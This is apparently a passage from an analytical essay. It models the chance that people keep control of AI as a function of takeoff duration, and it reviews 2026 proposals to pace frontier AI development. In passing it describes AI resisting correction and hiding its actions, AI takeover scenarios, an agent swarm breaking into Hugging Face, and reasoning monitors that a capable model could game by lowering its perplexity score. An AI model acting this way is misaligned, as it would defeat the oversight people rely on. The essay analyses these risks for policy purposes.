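Here C(*t*) is the control curve, p(*t*) is the density of the distribution over durations, and *a* and *b* are its bounds. Suppose takeoff could last only a month or ten years, with equal probability, and people had a 10% chance of keeping control in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. The overall chance that people keep control would be half of 10% plus half of 80%, or 45%. The integral is the same weighted average over a continuous range of durations.

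The examples below assume that takeoff happens and that people need two years to respond, which might be enough time to pass a law and make companies comply.

### A hard threshold

In the simplest case, people keep control if takeoff lasts more than two years and lose it otherwise. The integral then reduces to the probability that takeoff lasts more than two years. With a linear-uniform prior from 1 day to 100 years, that is 98%. With a log-uniform prior, it is the share of the logarithmic range that lies above τ:

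P(control) = ln(*b*/τ) / ln(*b*/*a*) = ln 50 / ln 36,525 = 37%

Lowering the shortest duration to 1 minute reduces the chance that people keep control to 22%, and raising it to 1 month increases it to 55%. Under this rule, people lose control whether takeoff lasts a minute or a month, but the 1-minute lower bound adds several orders of magnitude of durations in which they always lose. The linear prior gives 98% with any of these lower bounds, so someone who adopts it is almost sure, before looking at any evidence about AI, that people will keep control.

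### A gradual curve

A sudden jump from no chance to certainty at two years is unrealistic. A smoother choice is the control curve with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%:

C(T) = T / (T + τ)

With τ at two years, a takeoff of six months gives a 20% chance of control, one of two years gives 50% and one of eight years gives 80%. Multiplying the curve by the log-uniform density gives

P(control) = ∫ [*t* / (*t* + τ)] × [1 / (*t* ln(*b*/*a*))] d*t*

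The two *t*'s cancel, which leaves 1/(*t* + τ) to integrate. Its integral is a logarithm, so

P(control) = ln((*b* + τ)/(*a* + τ)) / ln(*b*/*a*)

For bounds of 1 day and 100 years, this is ln 50.9 / ln 36,525, or 37% again. The linear-uniform prior also has a closed form, 1 − τ ln((*b* + τ)/(*a* + τ)) / (*b* − *a*), which gives 92%.

| Prior over takeoff duration | Hard threshold at 2 years | Gradual curve, τ = 2 years |
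|---|---|---|
| Linear-uniform, 1 day to 100 years | 98% | 92% |
| Log-uniform, 1 day to 100 years | 37% | 37% |
| Log-uniform, 1 minute to 100 years | 22% | 22% |
| Log-uniform, 1 month to 100 years | 55% | 55% |

Replacing the hard threshold with the gradual curve barely changes the log-uniform estimates because the curve is symmetrical around τ on a logarithmic scale. With τ at two years, the curve lowers the chance of keeping control by 20 percentage points for an eight-year takeoff and raises it by 20 points for a six-month one. Both durations differ from two years by a factor of four, so the log-uniform prior weights them equally and the changes cancel. The linear prior puts almost no probability below two years, so its estimate falls because almost nothing offsets the reductions for longer takeoffs.

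Even a much flatter curve makes little difference to the answer. The gradual curve climbs from 9% to 91% as duration increases a hundredfold. Replacing T and τ with their square roots spreads that climb over a ten-thousandfold increase, but the answer for 1 day to 100 years rises only to 39%.

Where τ falls between the bounds affects the estimate far more than how steeply control declines. With the same prior and the gradual curve, a response time of three weeks gives a 71% chance of control, and a response time of 13 years, the time from the ozone warning to a treaty, gives 21%. Well inside the bounds, each tenfold cut in τ adds about 22 percentage points. If one person has in mind shutting down a faulty system and another an international agreement, their disagreement about how steeply control declines is therefore minor. A forecaster who doesn't know which response will be necessary can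 average over τ as well. Equal weights on three weeks, two years and 13 years give 43%.

This calculation assumes that τ is the same in every takeoff. But if the AI that makes takeoff fast also helps people respond, τ will tend to be short when T is short. If response times shrank in exact proportion to takeoff, the ratio of T to τ would stay the same, and takeoff speed would not affect the estimate. Legislatures and courts probably wouldn't speed up that much, but a forecaster who expects a lot of trustworthy AI help should use a smaller τ for fast takeoffs.

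### The updated distribution

The same calculation works for the illustrative updated distribution, which is a log-uniform prior from 1 month to 30 years, reweighted to reflect the evidence of 2026. For each range of durations, the table multiplies the average value of the gradual curve by the probability of that range.

| Takeoff duration | Probability | Average chance of control | Contribution |
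|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 months | 8% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 3 to 12 months | 38% | 21% | 7.9% |
| 1 to 3 years | 30% | 46% | 14.0% |
| 3 to 10 years | 17% | 73% | 12.0% |
| 10 to 30 years | 8% | 89% | 6.7% |

The contributions add up to 41%. Nearly half of that comes from takeoffs that last more than three years, although their probability is only 25%.

With the hard threshold, the chance that people keep control is 35%, so the shape of the curve now matters somewhat. The updated distribution puts a lot of probability between three months and two years, where people have some chance under the gradual curve and none under the threshold. The differences between the curves cancel, as they did in the earlier examples, only when the distribution is roughly even on both sides of τ.

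The evidence slightly reduced the estimated chance that people keep control. The log-uniform prior from 1 month to 30 years gives 46% with either curve. The updated distribution gives a lower figure because it moves probability from very long takeoffs to takeoffs of around a year, which are too short for a two-year response.

### A floor and a ceiling

The calculation so far assumes that people are certain to lose control in an instantaneous takeoff and certain to keep it in an endless one. Neither assumption is realistic, since people might align AI in advance or lose control despite having plenty of time. Even forecasters who favour a long, careful takeoff expect some risk to remain. According to Rodriguez and Cox of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under his group's Plan A, which would spread the development of superintelligence over about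 a decade. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% in a similar scenario.

Suppose, then, that the chance of control never falls below 20% or rises above 80%:

C(T) = 0.2 + 0.6 × T / (T + τ)

The new answer is 20% plus 0.6 times the old one, so we don't need to integrate again. The last two rows use the previous section's alternative weights, one set favouring slower takeoffs and the other faster ones.

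| Distribution | Curve from 0% to 100% | Curve from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-uniform, 1 day to 100 years | 92% | 75% |
| Log-uniform, 1 day to 100 years | 37% | 42% |
| Updated distribution | 41% | 45% |
| Updated, sceptical weights | 53% | 52% |
| Updated, fast weights | 36% | 42% |

The floor and ceiling reduce the effect of any disagreement about speed by two-fifths. The gap between the linear and log-uniform priors narrows from 55 points to 33, and the gap between the sceptical and fast weights narrows from 17 to 10. Raising the floor from 20% to 40% would add 12 points to the updated distribution's estimate, more than the 10-point gap between the sceptical and fast weights. So anyone trying to improve the estimate should spend as much effort on whether advance alignment works as on how long takeoff will last.

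Under these assumptions, takeoff speed still accounts for most of the risk of losing control. The updated distribution gives a 55% chance that people lose control. Of that, 20 percentage points would remain however long takeoff lasted, and the other 35 come from having too little time.

The possibility of no takeoff needs a separate term. If the chance of no takeoff is 15%, and people would keep control 90% of the time without a takeoff and 45% of the time with one, the overall chance that people keep control is 0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 45%, or about 52%.

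The formula also shows what a more optimistic forecaster has to believe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5% to 10%. If losing control meant catastrophe, and takeoff followed the updated distribution with a two-year response time, a risk that low would require a floor (the chance that people keep control in a takeoff too fast for any response) of at least 83%, even with a ceiling of 100%. Someone who doubts the floor is that high can still defend a low risk by expecting a longer takeoff, a faster response, no takeoff at all, or a good outcome after people lose control.

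### MTAIR's map of the risks

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) links takeoff to risk in more detail. It maps the debate about catastrophic AI risk as a diagram of hypotheses joined by arrows, built in software that can also calculate with probabilities. It starts from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of disagreements and adds a literature review and conversations with experts.

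As *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* explains, AI ends up misaligned in this model if it is built, nobody aligned it in advance, and people cannot correct course afterwards. Takeoff speed mainly affects the last condition. When AI can resist correction, people are more likely to fail if they have less time to catch misbehaviour, if the AI's abilities are growing quickly, or if it is hiding what it is doing. Alignment in advance depends much less on speed, because it doesn't rely on catching problems as they arise.

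These conditions lead to a control curve much like the one above. If *A* is the chance of alignment in advance, and K(T) is the chance that people correct course when it fails, then

chance that AI ends up aligned = *A* + (1 − *A*) × K(T)

With *A* at 20% and K(T) equal to T/(T + τ), the chance that people keep control rises from 20% towards a ceiling of 100% as T increases, and the updated distribution gives 53%. The ceiling is lower in MTAIR's model because, even if AI is aligned, the people directing it may misuse it, or competition between groups may destroy most of what they value.

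Unlike a single control curve, MTAIR includes the effect of speed in several places. Faster growth widens the gap between the leading AI project and the rest, which makes it more likely that one project can dominate the world. It also makes society more likely to become so dependent on AI that people can no longer switch it off. If both effects are real, the ceiling is lower in a fast takeoff, and a fixed ceiling of 80% understates how much speed matters.

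*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* measures takeoff speed as the rate of economic growth once high-level AI has matured as a technology, rather than as a duration. For cases without an intelligence explosion, the project planned to describe that rate with a log-normal distribution because the rate was uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Applying a response time of two years to this model requires first deciding how much growth counts as takeoff. If the economy doubled every month, for example, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months and a millionfold in 20.

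MTAIR's posts give no probabilities for these links, so the model cannot be used to check the 45%. It does list routes that a forecaster should consider when choosing the floor and ceiling. The project also acknowledges that the model's logic is too binary and leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control.

### Gan's hazard model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the risk of catastrophe numerically. The model adds up the monthly hazard over the takeoff to get a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). The table shows four of Gan's results as chances of avoiding catastrophe, alongside the gradual curve.

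| Takeoff duration | 18 months | 30 months | 55 months | 69 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's model | 25% | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| T/(T + τ), τ = 2 years | 43% | 56% | 70% | 74% |

Both curves reach the halfway point at 2 to 2.5 years, but Gan's climbs much more steeply. The agreement on the midpoint means little because it follows from the inputs each calculation assumes.

Gan's figures also can't simply replace C(T) in the integral. They describe one technology that developers push forward at different speeds. For a takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed, Gan still assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. The model therefore can't show whether a naturally slow takeoff is safer than a naturally fast one, which is what C(T) has to show.

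The model is more useful for checking why the curve should rise at all. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, separates "state hazard", the danger of each month spent with a model of a given ability, from "step hazard", the danger of each advance to a stronger one. If step hazard were the only danger and people learned nothing along the way, the length of the takeoff would make no difference. A longer takeoff would be worse if there were only state hazard. At a constant 1% a month, people would have an 84% chance of getting through 18 months and a 30% chance of getting through ten years. A longer takeoff helps in the model only because safety research has more time to reduce the danger of the later, stronger systems, and nobody has measured how quickly it does so.

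Gan places three-quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only about the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. Two takeoffs of equal length could therefore carry very different risks if one slowed down near the end, and a curve that depends only on T cannot represent that difference.

### Common errors

An easy mistake is to put the mean duration into the control curve instead of integrating over the whole distribution. The log-uniform prior from 1 day to 100 years has a mean of 9.5 years, for which the gradual curve gives an 83% chance of control, but integrating gives 37%. For the updated distribution, the mean of 3.1 years gives 61% instead of 41%. Using the mean overestimates the chance because a few very long takeoffs raise the mean, while the curve flattens out, so their extra length adds little to the chance of control. Using the median gives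 underestimates here, 21% for the prior and 37% for the updated distribution. Gan's main calculation follows a single 18-month path, although the AI Futures Model's forecasts for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Another error is to take the duration from one definition of takeoff and the response time from another. Davidson's 2023 forecast, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, was that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them, then less than a year to become significantly superhuman. If people need two years to respond, the same forecast implies that they keep control on the first measure and lose it on the second. The takeoff and the response time should be measured from the same starting point. If people could begin responding when AI does 20% of jobs, T should include the years after that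 point.

Counting the same evidence twice is harder to spot. METR considers the AI Futures Model extremely sensitive to time horizons, so a forecaster who adopts its output and then shifts towards a faster takeoff because time horizons are growing quickly has used the same trend twice. Applying the weights behind the updated distribution a second time would cut the chance of control from 41% to 37% without any new information. Evidence can also be counted twice across parts of the integral. The slow response to the Medicare breach is a reason to choose a longer τ, but someone who also lowers the ceiling for that reason has counted the delay twice. Published estimates of takeover risk usually include a view about takeoff speed, so they are unsuitable as a floor or ceiling.

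Finally, people may read an illustrative figure as a forecast. The 75% in Gan's model comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes hypothetical assessors who expect an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also labels them illustrative and repeats the calculation with 25%. A reader who sees the 75% only as a result in Gan's paper might mistake it for independent support, but it is an input to the model. The 45% from the updated distribution deserves the same caution because it depends on an invented floor and ceiling, a two-year response time and weights chosen by judgment.

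## Judging how much control a slowdown buys

The calculations so far treat takeoff duration as something to predict, but people partly choose it. AI companies decide how much computing power to use for research and how soon a new model starts helping to build the next one, and governments could limit both. A slowdown can multiply the length of takeoff by some factor or add a fixed amount of time, and the two have quite different effects.

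### Stretching every takeoff

Suppose people keep control whenever takeoff lasts longer than the response time τ, and a slowdown makes every takeoff *k* times as long. The original duration T then only has to be longer than τ/*k*. With a log-uniform prior between *a* and *b*,

P(control) = ln(*kb*/τ) / ln(*b*/*a*)

Without the slowdown the chance is ln(*b*/τ) / ln(*b*/*a*), so the slowdown adds

gain = ln *k* / ln(*b*/*a*)

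The response time cancels out, so doubling the length of takeoff adds the same amount whether people need two months or two years. (This holds as long as τ/*k* is still above *a*. Once it falls below, every takeoff is long enough.)

Under a log-uniform prior with bounds of 1 day and 100 years, doubling the length of takeoff raises the chance of human control by 7 percentage points, and a tenfold increase raises it by 22. If the shortest takeoff is 1 month, a doubling adds 10 points, because the range contains fewer doublings and each one covers more of the probability. With a two-year response time and the wider bounds, doubling the length of takeoff raises the chance of control from 37% to 44%, and reaching 50% would take nearly a fourfold increase. Under the linear-uniform prior, the same doubling adds only 1 point, since the chance is already 98%.

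### Adding a fixed delay

If a slowdown adds a time *d* to every takeoff, people keep control when T is longer than τ − *d*. The gain is

gain = ln(τ / (τ − *d*)) / ln(*b*/*a*)

for any delay shorter than τ. With a two-year response time, a one-year delay adds 7 points, exactly as much as a doubling, because both halve the shortest takeoff that people can handle. A two-year delay adds 63 points and makes control certain. More than half of that gain comes from the last of the 24 months, which is a product of the hard threshold and not something to plan around.

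The gradual curve, T/(T + τ), gives more sensible results. The table uses it with a two-year response time. The last row averages over the updated distribution.

| Takeoff at full speed | No slowdown | Twice as long | One year longer | Two years longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 8% | 35% | 51% |
| 1 year | 33% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 years | 60% | 75% | 67% | 71% |
| 10 years | 83% | 91% | 85% | 86% |
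| Updated distribution | 41% | 54% | 56% | 65% |

A one-year delay adds 31 points to the estimate of human control for a one-month takeoff and about 1 point for a ten-year takeoff. Doubling the length of a one-month takeoff has little effect, since two months are also too short for most responses. Someone who fears a very fast takeoff should therefore prefer rules that impose a minimum time over rules that reduce the pace by a percentage.

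If the chance of control can't fall below 20% or rise above 80%, every gain is three-fifths as large. A one-year delay then raises the chance from 45% to 54%.

### When the extra time counts

These gains depend on the delay falling within the takeoff. If a company postpones its automated coder by a year and then goes at full speed, takeoff starts later but lasts no longer. People can use that year to prepare, which may raise the floor of the control curve, but they cannot study systems that don't exist yet. The AI Futures Project notes that slowing down early mostly lengthens the wait for the automated coder and lengthens takeoff less.

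The group thinks extra time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when going too fast is most dangerous and the AI available for safety research is most capable. Limiting research to a constant share of computing power, however, adds most of the extra time earlier, when AI is less capable.

People also have to use the time. If they waste half of a one-year delay, it works like a six-month delay, and the gain on the updated distribution falls from 15 points to 9. A year of extra alignment research does little if the missing response is a law and nobody is drafting it.

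### Gan's model of racing companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) examines whether companies would slow down at all. It models three companies as they progress from an automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a constant share of its computing power for research that makes AI more capable, devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the company chooses. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%.

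A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all of them. If they all survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5.

Gan asks how much safer another month of delay must make the industry before a company accepts it. If one rule binds all three companies, a month is worth taking when it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which covers the cost of receiving profits later. A company racing the others requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Its threshold is higher by 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and by another 7.5 because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

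| Case | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Winning the prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

All the figures in the racing row are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example, then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose a research share of 50%. Gan acknowledges that this setting is also largely responsible for the finding that the contest explains most of the companies' reluctance to slow down.

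The result for the 12-month deadline also depends heavily on the assumed productivity of safety research. Gan set this so that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would cut the risk to 40%, a figure that also comes from the worked example, where it described a different policy. The 47% risk that remains after a 12-month slowdown is therefore not independent evidence of how much a year can reduce the risk. For an 18-month takeoff, a one-year delay adds 13 points of control under the gradual curve with a two-year response time, less than half the 28 points it adds in Gan's model.

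The 6% figure needs the most extrapolation, because it assumes that safety research keeps reducing the danger by the same proportion each month for almost six years. Without any such progress, companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The share of computing power spent on research is only 0.06%, but after 69 months of repeated doubling the companies have nearly 3,000 times as much computing power, so that share is more than everything they started with.

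The comparison between acting alone and acting together depends less on the 75% risk at full speed. When one company adopts the coordinated share, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A common rule reduces the risk about four times as much. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from going faster as it did before. In the model, raising every company's safety share to 25% would lower the racing risk only to 54%, partly because the companies would respond by racing harder.

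Ideal open source, in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately, would slow the companies as much as a common rule would, because none of them could get ahead. But the model leaves out foreign developers, who would receive the discoveries too. A common rule among American companies could last 69 months only if nobody else caught up first.

### Amodei's case for pacing without a pause

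In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads the company leading the AI race, argued for slowing it down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

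Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show what can go wrong, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend it on alignment. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

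Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He instead outlines a law that includes a speed limit. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which in effect sets a minimum generation time.

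Anthropic also acted on its own, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and adopting a 14-day waiting period, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

The main objection to these measures is that they gain very little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delays using the AI Futures Project's model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), another proposal from the group, would cap the share of computing power that companies spend on improving AI. The last column below shows the results of applying the gradual curve and the updated distribution to the estimated delays.

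| Measure | Estimated delay | Most it could add to the chance of control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | 2–3 days | 0.1–0.2 points |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | about 4 weeks | 1–2 points |
| 60–90 day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 5–7 points |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | about 1 year | 15 points |

The gains are upper limits because some of the delay may come before takeoff. The estimated delays are also uncertain. In Li and colleagues' equation, a three-month lag more than doubled the time needed for a thousandfold gain in software, a much larger effect than Lifland estimated. The two calculations have different end points, and only Lifland's includes a growing supply of chips. Lifland still calls waiting periods promising and recommends making them longer. The six-week postponement may also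 improve security more than its effect on speed suggests.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, particularly under a plan from the leading company. Amodei's proposed law partly addresses this objection by letting the government block dangerous training and releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that tries to improve others' safety practices by leading the field also draws them into a race to superintelligence. Amodei himself admits that leading the field accelerates it.

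### The AI Futures Project's case for many years

Lifland and colleagues disagree with Amodei mostly about how much time people need. They do not think researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI doing much of the research.

In the calculation, this is a disagreement about τ, the time people need to respond. If they need one year, a one-year delay raises the chance of control on the updated distribution from 54% to 71%. If they need ten years, the same delay raises it only from 17% to 24%. With the two-year response time used above, a four-year delay gives a 75% chance of control and a ten-year delay gives 86%.

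The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by 4 to 8 months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A US slowdown could therefore provide only about a year of extra time, while an international agreement could provide years and possibly decades.

The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Its preferred agreement, Plan A, would make all AI research public. This would remove much of the incentive to do secret work on capabilities and make cheating easier to detect. Countries would also modify AI chips to run existing models but not train new ones. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would resume development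 as slowly as it could without losing the lead, while trying to slow China down.

The obvious objection to a pause is that China might refuse to join, or sign and cheat, and the United States would then lose its lead. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It also argues that an American slowdown would slow China, which would have less to copy.

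Progress can also build up during a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. Gan's assumptions about computing power show how this could happen. If companies stop capabilities research for a year at the start of an 18-month takeoff but keep installing chips, they resume with four times as much computing power, and research goes twice as fast. The rest of takeoff then lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays the end by only about 5 months. After a two-year pause, the rest of takeoff would last between six and seven months.

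The pause still gives people a year to study an automated coder, but the most dangerous stage then passes faster than it would have without the pause. The AI Futures Project calls unused chips "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapses, and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with them. A long pause is therefore safer if it also limits chips, or if people lift it gradually.

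Leicht prefers pacing, in which people adjust the speed of development to how secure and prepared they are, but complains that nobody has settled what it would mean in practice. Larsen and Dean's cap is one attempt to settle it. Auditors would check how each company divides its computing power, which is easier to measure than risk. Larsen and Dean think the year it would gain would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and they would use that time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

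### Christiano's case for pausing until security improves

Paul Christiano, who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year, would stop progress in algorithms until AI companies can protect their models and research secrets. He argues in Patel's interview that a slowdown in the middle of an intelligence explosion would otherwise have serious downsides. If a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance someone would steal the system or the methods behind it. The company might then see its models going wrong and still be unable to slow down. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking as a private citizen.

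This argument is about whether people could maintain a delay, while the table of delays is based on the assumption that they could. Suppose a one-year delay during takeoff would add 15 points if people maintained it. If poor security gave them a 30% chance of doing so, the delay would add 4.5 points on average. If better security raised that chance to 70%, it would add 10.5. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a pause before takeoff, by giving people time to improve security, could increase control without making takeoff longer.

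The pause would also have drawbacks, since rivals who did not join would keep improving their algorithms and chips would keep accumulating. But an American lead is worth less if rivals can steal what American companies build. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could even leave the United States further ahead when superhuman AI arrives. That depends on how quickly companies can protect themselves against theft by a determined government. If the pause had no deadline, it could also last long enough for rivals to catch up.

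### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limiting AI by ability instead of by time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that AI companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved.

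Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower score is better. In a post quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he proposes that companies agree not to go below a given score until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

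A limit tied to milestones has an advantage over a fixed delay because it lasts until people are ready. If they need two years to build a better monitor, the limit holds for two years. This nearly makes takeoff duration depend on response time, but only for the responses that the milestones cover and only if companies keep the agreement.

Whether the proposed limit would work depends on how capability is measured. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that perplexity ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. A limit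 based on perplexity would encourage companies to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

Companies could also manipulate the score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) remarks that an extremely capable model could surely do without the letter Z, so a poor score at predicting ordinary text would not prove that a model was weak. Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which makes each piece easier to predict and lowers the score.

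Downes (2026), commenting on the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair if companies can raise the limit whenever they judge their own safeguards adequate, but it would be weaker if outsiders set the milestones and checked whether companies had met them. Larsen and colleagues consider a limit on perplexity worse than other ways of slowing AI but better than nothing, and would include it in a wider set of rules.
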